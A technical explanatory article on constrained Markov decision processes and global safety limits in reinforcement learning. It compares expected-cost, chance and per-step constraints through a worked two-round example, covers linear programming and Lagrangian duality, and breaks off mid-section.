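# Global constraints in constrained Markov decision processes: safety limits on whole runs rather than single steps

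## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and when is a constraint global?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, earning as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of cost within a limit. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The cost might be fuel, money, wear on a motor or a count of dangerous events. Separating cost from reward lets a designer state a safety requirement directly, instead of including it in the reward and having to find the right weights.

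A constraint is global when it applies to a whole run of decisions rather than to any single step. For example, a delivery van may be limited to one tank of fuel for a whole trip, with the driver free to choose where to use it. A rule that a robot arm must never exceed a certain torque is not global, because it applies at every instant.

### The parts of the model

An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. After each action the agent receives a reward, and transition probabilities determine which state comes next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

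A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) starts from the most general version, in which a policy may use the entire history, including past costs, and may choose actions at random. Researchers often study simpler policies, such as Markovian ones, which use only the current state and perhaps the time, or deterministic ones, which never randomise. A run (also called a trajectory or episode) is one complete sequence of states and actions. Because transitions are random, the same policy can produce many different runs.

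The horizon is the number of steps in a run, and it may be infinite. Many models also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t. With an infinite horizon, this keeps the total finite. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. With γ = 0.95, a run then lasts about 20 steps on average. When the horizon is finite and known, γ can be 1. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, discounted or not, over the runs it can produce.

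A CMDP adds one or more cost functions to a Markov decision process, so that each step brings a cost as well as a reward. It also adds a budget, which is the most cost that the constraint allows. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book and give the usual definition, which discounts costs just like rewards. Discounting may be unsuitable when the cost stands for harm, because later harm counts for less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a cost of 1 incurred 50 steps into a run counts as only about 0.08 against the budget.

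The general problem is short to write. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put it as

maximise V(π) subject to f(π) ≤ 0,

where π is the policy, V(π) its value, and f a function that turns the policy into one number. A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint. All the difficulty hides in f, and the survey collects seven common choices for it.

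Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrower but still flexible form, in which the expected value of g must be at most 0 and g can be any bounded function of the entire run. If g is the run's total cost minus the budget, the constraint limits the average total cost. If g is 1 − δ for a run that enters an unsafe state and −δ for any other run, the constraint keeps the probability of an unsafe run at or below δ. A designer can sometimes choose costs so that the limit on average total cost implies the limit on probability, but Mestres and colleagues show that the two limits are not equivalent.

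Many authors use "CMDP" only for problems that limit the expected total cost, while McMahan uses it for any MDP with a cost criterion and a budget. Comparing different kinds of constraints requires the broader definition.

### A two-round example

Suppose that an agent plays two rounds with a budget of 1. In each round it chooses between two actions:

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 |
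| Fast | 3 | 1 with probability one half, otherwise 0 |

The random draws in the two rounds are independent, the agent learns the first round's cost before it chooses again, and there is no discounting. Without a constraint, the best policy is to play "fast" twice, for a value of 6. The total cost is 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half of them, and 2 in the remaining quarter. Whether this policy is acceptable with a budget of 1 depends on what the budget applies to.

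### From a single step to many runs

At the smallest scale, the limit applies to each step or state separately. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) call a policy feasible at this scale if the cost of every transition in every run stays within a fixed limit. Their examples are a car that must not collide and a robot that may let go of a glass only above a stable surface. Kushwaha and colleagues add altitude corridors for drones and torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) observe that such a constraint often amounts to a list of safe actions for each state and time.

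A broader limit applies to the total cost of a run, so a high-cost step is allowed if the costs of the other steps are low enough. In the example, a run with a total cost of 2 exceeds the limit even if every other run has zero cost.

A limit can also apply to the distribution of runs, meaning how often the policy produces runs of each sort. The average total cost and the share of runs that go over budget are both properties of this distribution, but they can behave very differently. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) points out that a limit on the probability of overspending depends on how the total cost is distributed around the threshold, so a small error in the model can turn a feasible policy into an infeasible one. In the two-round example, raising the cost of the bad outcome of "fast" from 1 to 1.01 barely changes the average, but it raises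 the share of always-fast runs over budget from one quarter to three quarters.

Finally, one budget can cover many runs together, for instance all the episodes of a training process. McMahan calls this a knapsack constraint. But in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) use the term both for work that limits the cost of each episode and for work that limits the total violation during training. They also note that in these models, the policy produced by training need not satisfy any constraint.

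Gan and Mandal propose a constraint on a scale between the step and the run. After every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run must stay below a threshold that depends on the current state. They worry that under a limit that applies only from the start, low costs early on can offset high costs later, and good runs can offset bad ones in the average. Their example starts in one of two states, with equal probability, and both lead to a third state where the agent can accept a cost of 1 for a reward of 1. One starting state has a threshold of 0 and the other a threshold of 1. If the policy depends only on the current state, the agent must refuse the reward every time, because half of the runs began where the threshold was 0. If the policy also depends on the starting state, the agent can take the reward in the other half.

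Gan and Mandal apply the word "global" to the standard limit on expected total cost. Mestres and colleagues speak of "trajectory-level" constraints and include limits on probability as well. It seems best to treat "global" as a description of scale rather than of one formula, covering any limit on a whole run, on the distribution of runs or on many runs together. A constraint's name is not a reliable guide to its scale. Wachi and colleagues list a "state constraint" that limits the expected, discounted number of visits to unsafe states over an episode. Its costs belong to individual states, but the limit is global, and a policy can satisfy it while still occasionally entering an unsafe state.

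### Expectation, chance and certainty

McMahan arranges the main constraints on accumulated cost in a grid, according to how they treat randomness and when they apply. A constraint can limit the expected cost, limit the probability of overspending (a chance constraint), or hold almost surely (with probability one). It can apply only to the final total or to the running total at every step, which McMahan calls "anytime". Here C(t) is the cost accumulated over the first t steps, H is the horizon, B is the budget, and δ is the allowed probability of overspending. E and P denote expectation and probability.

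| | Final total | Running total at all times |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[C(H)] ≤ B | E[C(t)] ≤ B for every t |
| Chance | P[C(H) > B] ≤ δ | P[C(t) > B] ≤ δ for every t |
| Almost sure | P[C(H) ≤ B] = 1 | P[C(t) ≤ B] = 1 for every t |

If no cost is negative, the two columns match in all three rows, because the running total never falls and a run that finishes within budget was within budget throughout. This applies to the two-round example and to the formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, which assume costs between 0 and 1.

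When costs can be negative, a limit on the final total is different from a limit on the running total. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car's fuel, where burning fuel is a cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. A driver who starts with a full 50-litre tank, burns 30 litres, takes on 20 and burns another 30 has running totals of 30, 10 and 40. A plan to burn 60 litres and then take on 20 also finishes at 40, so it satisfies a limit of 50 on the final total, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the pump. As McMahan and Zhu put it, "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". When a later credit cannot undo the effect of exceeding the budget, the limit should apply to the running total.

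The anytime chance constraint limits the risk at each moment separately, because "for every t" stands outside the probability, so the share of runs that are unsafe at some point can exceed δ. Suppose that δ is 10% and that a tenth of a company's vans overspend in the morning and make it up by noon, while a different tenth overspend in the afternoon. No more than 10% of the vans are over budget at any moment, but 20% overspend at some point in the day. With more steps, this share can grow to as much as H times δ. Wachi and colleagues also describe a stricter alternative, the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. The two forms are equivalent in the almost-sure row, because if each of finitely many conditions holds with probability one, they all hold together with probability one.

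The grid covers the best-known formulations that depend on a sum of costs, but many global constraints fall outside it. Examples include a limit on the average cost of the worst runs and a requirement about the order in which events happen.

### A limit on each step

The simplest way to handle a budget for a whole run is to divide it among the steps. In the two-round example, an equal split gives each round a hard limit of one half. "Fast" sometimes costs 1, which is over the limit, so the agent can never choose it. The agent must therefore choose "slow" in both rounds, for a value of 2 and a cost of 0.

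That solution depends on the constraint being hard. Wachi and colleagues also list constraints that limit each step's expected cost. Under an expected limit of one half per round, "fast" would be allowed, because its average cost is exactly one half. A per-step constraint can therefore average over runs, but not over steps.

A hard limit on every step is easy to check, because whether a step complies depends only on that step. Nobody has to keep a running total or estimate a probability over thousands of runs. The limit also applies in every situation, including those the agent rarely reaches, where a limit on an average might permit almost anything. Engineers can often enforce it with a filter between the policy and the machine that replaces unsafe actions. A limit on every step is the natural way to rule out a collision or a dropped glass, because earlier careful steps don't make up for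 either one.

An agent can satisfy a constraint at the current step and still be unable to satisfy it for the rest of the run. A car speeding toward a wall has not yet broken a rule against collisions when it gets too close to brake, but by then every available action leads to a violation. This is why several of the methods in the survey by Zhao and colleagues learn to predict whether the agent can keep complying, instead of looking only at the immediate cost.

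A fixed per-step limit prevents the agent from offsetting higher spending in one step with lower spending in another. An agent that plays "fast" in the first round and "slow" in the second earns 4 and can never spend more than 1 in total. The equal split rules this policy out even though it stays within the budget in every run. Raising the limit to 1 in both rounds is too permissive, because the agent can then play "fast" twice and spend 2. A limit of 1 for the first round and 0 for the second would permit the policy that earns 4, but in a less symmetrical problem the designer would have to know in advance which steps should get more of the budget.

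McMahan and Zhu warn that if a designer tightens a per-step limit until the total is safe, the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one that respects the budget. For example, if the reward for "fast" rises from 3 to 1,000, the agent with a limit of one half per round still earns 2, while the policy that plays "fast" once and then "slow" earns 1,001 without ever exceeding the budget.

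## What does a limit on the expected total cost ask of a policy?

If the limit applies to the total cost averaged over runs, the agent can spend its budget at whichever steps bring the most reward. This is the standard constraint from Altman's book, and Wachi and colleagues describe it as one of the most popular. The agent solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r and c are the reward and cost of that step, B is the budget, and the sums run over all steps. A problem can have several constraints of this kind, each with its own cost and budget.

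In the two-round example, a limit of 1 on the expected total cost doesn't change the agent's best policy. Playing "fast" twice has an expected cost of exactly 1, so the agent can still do it and earn 6, even though the total cost exceeds 1 in one run in four. A limit of 0.75 rules out always playing "fast" twice, so the agent has to accept a lower expected reward.

### Choosing frequencies first

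It is hard to search for the best policy directly, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others. The usual method is to choose the frequencies first and work out the policy afterwards. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is how often, on average, a policy is in state s and takes action a. With discounting, early visits count for more:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

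The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of x add up to 1. The expected total reward is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The expected total cost has the same formula, with c in place of r. Both totals are therefore linear in x, which makes the problem tractable.

Not every table of frequencies is achievable, because the agent cannot be in a state more often than it gets there. The flow equations express this, with one equation for each state s′:

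Σ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

The left side sums x over the actions in s′, which gives the frequency of s′. On the right, ρ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′, and the last sum covers every state and action that could lead to s′.

Maximising the reward subject to the flow equations, the cost limit and x ≥ 0 is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently for models of moderate size. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is then x(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. If the agent spends 10% of its time in a state, including 4% playing "fast" there, it should play "fast" in that state with probability 40%. If a state has frequency zero, the division is impossible and any action there is consistent with the solution. This is harmless as long as the model is right and the agent never reaches that state.

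In the two-round example there is no discounting, so x can count how often the agent plays each action in each round. Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities of playing "fast" in rounds one and two. The flow equations require the agent to be in each round exactly once, so it plays "slow" with probabilities 1 − f₁ and 1 − f₂. The value is 2 + 2(f₁ + f₂) and the expected cost is (f₁ + f₂)/2. With a limit of 0.75, f₁ + f₂ can be at most 1.5, so the highest possible value is 5. One solution is f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, which means playing "fast" in round one and flipping a fair coin to choose the action in round two.

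An implementation has to scale the occupancy measure and the totals consistently. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* leave the factor 1 − γ out of the occupancy measure, so the reward and cost need no division by it. Kushwaha and colleagues include the factor in x but do not divide the totals by it, so with γ = 0.95 their linear program would allow 20 times the intended cost.

### Why the best policy may randomise

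An ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but adding a single cost limit can change this. If the agent looks only at the round number and never randomises, it can play "fast" zero, one or two times, for values of 2, 4 and 6 and expected costs of 0, 0.5 and 1. With a limit of 0.75, the best of these policies has a value of 4 and leaves a third of the limit unused, whereas the coin flip uses all of it.

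The number of constraints limits how much a policy needs to randomise. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that if some policy satisfies all M constraints of a problem, there is an optimal stationary policy (one that doesn't depend on the time) that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, the agent has to mix two actions in at most one state. For a finite model, this is because the linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero entries than there are flow equations and cost limits combined. Each state the agent visits needs one non-zero entry, which leaves at most M for additional actions.

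A stationary policy may still randomise many times, because the agent can keep returning to the same state. The same paper describes another optimal policy that stops randomising after some step. The agent can also do all its randomising before the run begins. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total reward Markov decision processes* gives an algorithm that represents a randomised policy's occupancy measure as a mixture of the occupancy measures of finitely many deterministic policies, each differing from the next in one state. In the example, half of the runs would use "fast, fast" and half "fast, slow".

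An agent can sometimes do without a coin by using the randomness of its environment. Suppose that it remembers the cost of the first round and plays "fast" again only if that cost was 0. This happens in half of all runs, so the agent still plays "fast" 1.5 times on average. This cautious policy never spends more than 1, while the coin-flip policy does so in one run in eight. A reckless agent might do the opposite and play "fast" again only if the first round did cost something. The total costs are then distributed as follows:

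| When the agent plays "fast" again | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the first round cost 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| On a fair coin flip | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Only if the first round cost 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three policies have an average reward of 5 and an average cost of 0.75, so all three are optimal. Nothing in the problem favours the cautious policy over the reckless one, whose total cost exceeds 1 as often as that of an agent that always plays "fast". If the states in the linear program record only the round, the program can't represent the cautious policy.

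Memory cannot always substitute for randomisation. With a limit of 0.7, the best deterministic policy earns 4, even if it remembers the first cost, while a randomised policy earns 4.8. Ruling out randomisation also makes the general problem computationally much harder.

### The multiplier as a price

Instead of enforcing the limit directly, the designer can charge the agent for cost. The Lagrangian of the problem is

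L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − B),

where V(π) and C(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP in which each step pays r − λc, so the designer can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

With this penalty, "fast" is worth 3 − λ/2 in the example and "slow" is worth 1, so the agent prefers "fast" when λ is below 4 and "slow" when it is above 4. For each λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on what any feasible policy can earn. With a limit of 0.75, this bound is 6 − λ/4 for λ up to 4 and 2 + 3λ/4 beyond that. The bound is lowest at λ = 4, where it equals 5, the same as the best feasible policy earns. The duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible value, is therefore zero in this example.

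The price also shows how much the limit reduces the reward. Raising the budget from 0.75 to 1 raises the best value from 5 to 6, or 4 units of reward per unit of budget. Raising the budget above 1 does not increase the best value further.

For finite models, the absence of a duality gap follows from linear programming theory, and Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proved similar results for total costs under suitable conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to continuous states and actions. The extension requires bounded rewards and costs, as well as Slater's condition, which holds when some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit. The example meets Slater's condition because playing "slow" twice costs 0, which is below the limit of 0.75. If costs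 are never negative, a limit of zero can't meet the condition, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

The result is not obvious, because the value is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap. The proof instead uses the best achievable value as a function of the budget. Averaging the occupancy measures of optimal policies for two budgets gives a measure that also satisfies the flow equations, so it belongs to some policy, whose reward and cost lie halfway between those of the original two. The best value at the midpoint budget is therefore at least the average of the best values at the two original budgets. This makes the best value a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition rules out a duality gap.

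The argument needs randomisation. If the agent in the example must use a deterministic policy based only on the round, its best value jumps from 2 to 4 to 6 as the budget grows. With a budget of 0.75, its best value is 4, but the lowest bound is still 5. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a gap between the best value and the lowest bound also appears when the transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range. The gap disappears when the probabilities are known exactly.

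Neural networks can represent policies only approximately. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting duality gap is at most proportional to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ. They acknowledge that common networks often output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of a distribution over actions, so this result may not cover them. They also tested an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved the penalized problem exactly at each stage. With a very coarse representation of the states, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

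### The right price may not give the right policy

With a Lagrange multiplier of 4, "fast" and "slow" are both worth 1 in the example, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian. That includes always playing "fast", which breaks the limit, and always playing "slow", which earns only 2. The correct multiplier therefore gives the best value without identifying a policy that achieves it.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. With fixed weights on the three regions, the agent either stays in one of the required regions forever or spends half its time in the middle, unless all the weights are equal, in which case every policy is optimal. They conclude that methods that adjust the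 weights do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy. The difficulty arises whenever the best policy must randomise, because for any fixed weights some deterministic policy does equally well.

Their solution is to keep adjusting the weight on each requirement after training. The agent learns what to do at every weight. While it runs, the weight on a requirement rises when the agent falls behind on it and drops when the agent gets ahead, so the weight reflects the shortfall so far. No single policy that the agent follows along the way solves the problem, but they prove that the long-run averages satisfy the requirements with probability one, with a reward close to the optimum. The guarantee covers one endless run, so it does not help if each run is short and the harm is done before the weight has had time to rise.

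### Dependence on where runs start

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal from every state, so it doesn't matter where runs begin. It can matter under a limit on expected total cost, because the expectation is an average over ρ, the distribution of starting states. Suppose that half of the runs in the example skip the first round and start in the second. Always playing "fast" then has an average cost of 1 in full runs and 0.5 in short ones, or 0.75 overall, which is within the limit. But full runs now exceed a total of 1 in one case in four, compared with one in eight under the coin-flip policy. The limit allows this extra risk in full runs only because the short runs lower the average. For a language model, the starting distribution is the mix of prompts, so changing the mix can change whether the model meets its limit.

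A plan that is optimal at the start can also look wrong partway through. The best-known example comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through the numbers. The example limits a long-run frequency instead of a total. On average over runs, the agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half of all runs lead to a part of the model where the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. The other half lead to a state where the agent chooses between two actions. One pays $10 a step, and the other pays $20 a step but puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time.

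The $20 action is not allowed when judged from the start, because the average of 20% and 10% is 15%. But in the state where the agent makes the choice, 10% is well below the limit, so refusing the extra money looks like a mistake. Chong and colleagues explain that the unlucky runs have used up part of the allowance, leaving a limit of 5% at the point of choice, for which the original plan is optimal. But they acknowledge Haviv's objection that bad luck that can no longer happen should not determine what the agent does now. They recommend applying constraints only to things the decision maker can control.

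The adjustment can also loosen the remaining limit, and it is largest for states the agent rarely reaches. If the budget is 1 and 99% of runs cost 0.5, the remaining 1% can cost 50.5 each without breaking the limit. This seems a more serious problem for safety than Haviv's, since the rare situations may be the ones the designer worries about most.

An agent must therefore keep to its original plan, or at least keep track of the remaining allowance. If the agent in the two-round example solves the problem again before round two with a fresh limit of 0.75, it will always choose "fast", because the average cost of that round is only 0.5. It then plays "fast" twice in every run, and its average total cost is 1, which is above the original limit of 0.75. Chow and Pavone (2015) avoid such conflicts in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* by making the remaining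 allowance part of the state.

An agent that solves the problem again partway through a run can end up worse off, whatever happens, than if it had followed another policy from the start. *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2012) gives an example in which the constraint is instead a limit on a risk measure that gives extra weight to long delays. A traveller drives to a junction, planning to take a detour if traffic is normal and the direct road if it is busy. The plan meets the risk limit when judged from home. But if traffic is busy, the direct road exceeds the limit when judged from the junction, so the traveller takes the detour in both cases. Another route from home would have been five minutes faster whatever the traffic.

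### Training with neural networks

When the state space is large, the linear program has too many variables to solve, so researchers train neural networks to satisfy the constraint approximately. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the policy in small steps. Each step aims to add the most reward while keeping the estimated expected cost within the limit. The estimates are imperfect, so the true cost can exceed the limit.

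Lagrangian training is more common. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that it is the dominant approach among methods that learn without a model of the environment. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) and adjusting that weight, which rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Other methods turn the limit on the whole run into conditions on single steps.

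The two-round example shows why training can be unstable. When the Lagrange multiplier is just below 4, the best response is to play "fast" twice, which has a cost of 1 and raises the multiplier. When it is just above 4, the best response is to play "slow" twice, which has a cost of 0 and lowers the multiplier three times as much. If the policy responds fully each time, training settles into a cycle with about three "fast" policies for every "slow" one. The average cost is 0.75 and the average value is 5, as the theory predicts. But an engineer who deploys the latest policy gets one that either breaks the limit or has a value of 2.

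Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, liken the usual update of the Lagrange multiplier to a controller that reacts only to the sum of past errors. Such a controller tends to overshoot, so they add terms that react to the current error and its rate of change. They report less oscillation and better results on a standard set of simulated tasks. The improvement may not be universal, since *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and ordinary Lagrangian training on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

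In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, though they had difficulty earning reward with robot arms. Methods based on CPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained training but were less safe than Lagrangian methods, particularly on tasks with many dimensions.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that Lagrangian methods that reuse data from earlier policies still oscillate frequently, repeatedly returning to policies with high reward and high risk. Its own method adds a quadratic penalty that steers the policy towards safe behaviour, and it met the cost limit on every task tested. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but it was tested only in simulation.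 It seems that current methods can reliably meet a limit on average cost in simulated tasks, but that basic Lagrangian training often does not.

### When an average is enough

A limit on the average suits small, frequent costs that add up across runs, such as fuel, money or wear. Over 10,000 runs of the coin-flip policy, the average cost will almost certainly be between 0.73 and 0.77. A company that pays the total bill has no reason to care which runs were expensive. The average is also easy to estimate from data, and no other global constraint fits into the linear program as directly.

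The case for limiting only the expected total cost is much weaker when one bad run does harm that good runs can't repair. For example, a patient who receives a dangerous dose does not benefit from the low doses of other patients. The constraint still lets safe runs offset harmful ones, because it limits only the average over runs.

*Saute RL* reports a case in which the average cost fell but the worst runs became more costly. In a simulated task in which a car drives to a goal, unconstrained training had an average cost of 19.9 per run, and 1% of runs cost more than 68. The method of Stooke and colleagues reduced the average to 13.7, the lowest of the three standard methods for limiting the expected cost, but 1% of its runs cost more than 83.

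## How can the probability of a harmful run be limited?

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run goes wrong, whatever the average cost. People who manage risky operations often state their requirements in this form. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars, ground operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) cites these thresholds as a reason to plan with an explicit limit on the probability of failure.

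### Two ways to define failure

A run can fail by entering an unsafe state or by costing too much. The joint chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state:

P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest share of runs that may fail. The other constraint limits the probability that the total cost C exceeds the budget B:

P(C > B) ≤ δ.

A designer can translate a constraint on entering unsafe states into a constraint on going over budget, and vice versa. If every unsafe state has a cost of 1, every other state has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0, a run goes over budget exactly when it enters an unsafe state. To translate a budget B into unsafe states when no cost is negative, the designer can add the running total to the state and treat every state with a total above B as unsafe.

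The probability of a harmful run depends on what counts as failure. If the agent in the two-round example always plays "fast", 25% of its runs exceed the budget of 1. If a single costly round counts as a failure, 75% of its runs fail.

Both constraints differ from a separate limit on the risk of each step. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) describe the separate version as requiring the next state to be safe with a given probability, given the current state. Small risks can then add up over the run, as with the delivery vans. Suppose each round in the example may be costly with a probability of at most 10%. The agent can then play "fast" with probability 0.2 in each round, and 19% of its runs contain at least one costly round.

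### Counting every violation

The older way to enforce a joint constraint is to keep the risks of the individual steps so small that their sum is at most δ. It relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) ≤ Σ P(sₜ is unsafe).

The sum on the right is the expected number of unsafe steps in a run. If this number is at most δ, then so is the probability of failure. Ono and colleagues therefore replace the joint constraint with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. This is an ordinary limit on expected total cost, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, so they can add a penalty for each unsafe step and search for the right penalty.

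The replacement is conservative because it counts every costly round, although a run can fail only once. Always playing "fast" produces one costly round per run on average, but only 75% of runs contain any. If the designer accepts costly rounds in 75% of runs, the exact constraint lets the agent play "fast" twice and earn 6. The replacement limits the expected number of costly rounds to 0.75, which lowers the best value to 5.

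The sum of the per-step violation probabilities equals the expected number of violations in a run, and how far it exceeds the probability of any violation depends on whether violations cluster. If they are independent and the sum is limited to δ, the excess is at most δ²/2, which is half a percentage point when δ is 10%. But if a robot that leaves its safe area stays outside for 20 steps on average, limiting the expected number of violations to 0.1 allows it to leave in only 0.5% of runs.

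Ono and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated path-planning task with rectangular obstacles and random disturbances. They compared the allowed risk with the share of 10,000 simulated runs that failed under the policy they found, and with the expected number of violations under that policy:

| Allowed risk | Runs that failed | Expected violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
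| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

Boole's inequality accounts only for the difference between the last two columns, which is small here. The 0.06% figure is rough because it rests on about six failures. The agent left some of the allowance unused also because the method could not find a policy whose expected count was exactly at the limit.

### Marking only the first violation

The conservatism disappears if the designer counts only the first violation in each run. Cordiano and colleagues do this by adding two flags to the state. The first, ξₜ, is 1 as long as every state up to step t has been safe, and 0 from the first violation onwards. The second flag marks the moment when the first one changes:

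ψₜ = ξₜ₋₁ − ξₜ.

If a run is unsafe at steps 7, 8 and 12, ψ is 1 at step 7 and 0 everywhere else. The sum of ψ over a run is therefore 1 if the run ever becomes unsafe and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is exactly the probability of failure. The constraint

E[Σ ψₜ] ≤ δ

has the same form as a limit on expected total cost, but it involves no approximation. Earlier work on runs of fixed length needed only the first flag, since it could check the flag at the end. The second flag makes the method work for runs that never end. Cordiano and colleagues also store the current discount factor in the state, because they discount the objective but not the risk, and the best trade-off between the two therefore changes over time.

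An endless run can meet a joint constraint only if the risk at each step falls towards zero. If every step carries the same independent risk, however small, a violation is eventually certain. A common way to avoid this is to assume that disturbances have a maximum size. Cordiano and colleagues show that the risks of a first violation can add up to less than δ without this assumption, if the controller keeps steering the system towards a safe point and the disturbances shrink as the system gets closer.

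In the two-round example, suppose that any costly round is a failure. A 10% limit then has different effects depending on what it applies to:

| The 10% limit applies to | Best value | Runs with a costly round |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of costly rounds | 2.4 | At most 10% |
| The probability of any costly round | 2.6 | 10% |
| The risk in each round separately | 2.8 | 19% |

Under the exact joint constraint, the agent plays "fast" in the first round with probability 0.2. If that round is costly, the agent always plays "fast" again, because the run has already failed and a second violation does not increase the probability of failure. This accounts for the extra 0.2 of value over the first row.

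Cordiano and colleagues point out the same effect: after the first violation, the best policy ignores safety and pursues only performance. In their simulated test, a vehicle must get past an obstacle, and if it hits the obstacle, it continues along the shortest path. Ignoring safety after the first violation makes sense if that violation ends the mission or does all the damage. But if a second collision is as harmful as the first, counting every violation is arguably the better constraint, not just a cautious approximation.

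### Duality for the joint constraint

Because the state includes the flags, the designer can penalize the agent by λ once per run, at the first violation. Cordiano and colleagues prove that this problem has no duality gap if some policy keeps the probability of failure strictly below δ (Slater's condition again). The argument is much the same as for expected total cost, except that the agent mixes two policies by choosing one at random before the run.

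The algorithm adjusts λ as ordinary Lagrangian training does, but uses the risk in place of the average cost. The proof that the calculation converges for each value of λ requires further conditions, including continuous dynamics, bounded costs and a zero probability of landing exactly on the edge of the safe region. Because the states are continuous, the algorithm trains neural networks to approximate the solution.

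In the obstacle test, δ was 10%, and the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs from one starting point. A rival controller that replanned at every step, using 25 sampled disturbances, hit it in 17% of runs and performed worse on the objective. It took an average of 2.94 seconds per decision, compared with 0.01 for the trained networks. Cordiano and colleagues note that the rival needed more samples and often ran out of its ten seconds of computing time, so the comparison is not very demanding.

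From 168 of 185 starting points, the vehicle hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of runs, which was the limit. From 11 points it hit the obstacle in 10% to 20% of runs, and from the remaining six in more than 20%, up to 71%. The proof guarantees safety for the exact solution, and the networks evidently weren't close enough to it everywhere.

### Why memory and randomness help

Suppose now that only a total cost above 1 counts as a failure, and that at most 10% of runs may fail. The best policy in the two-round example plays "fast" first. If the first round was free, the agent plays "fast" again, because it cannot go over budget any more. If the first round cost 1, another "fast" goes over budget half of the time, so the agent plays it with probability 0.4. The probability of failure is then ½ × 0.4 × ½ = 10%, and the value is

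3 + ½ × 3 + ½ × (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 5.4.

Without memory or without randomisation, the agent earns less:

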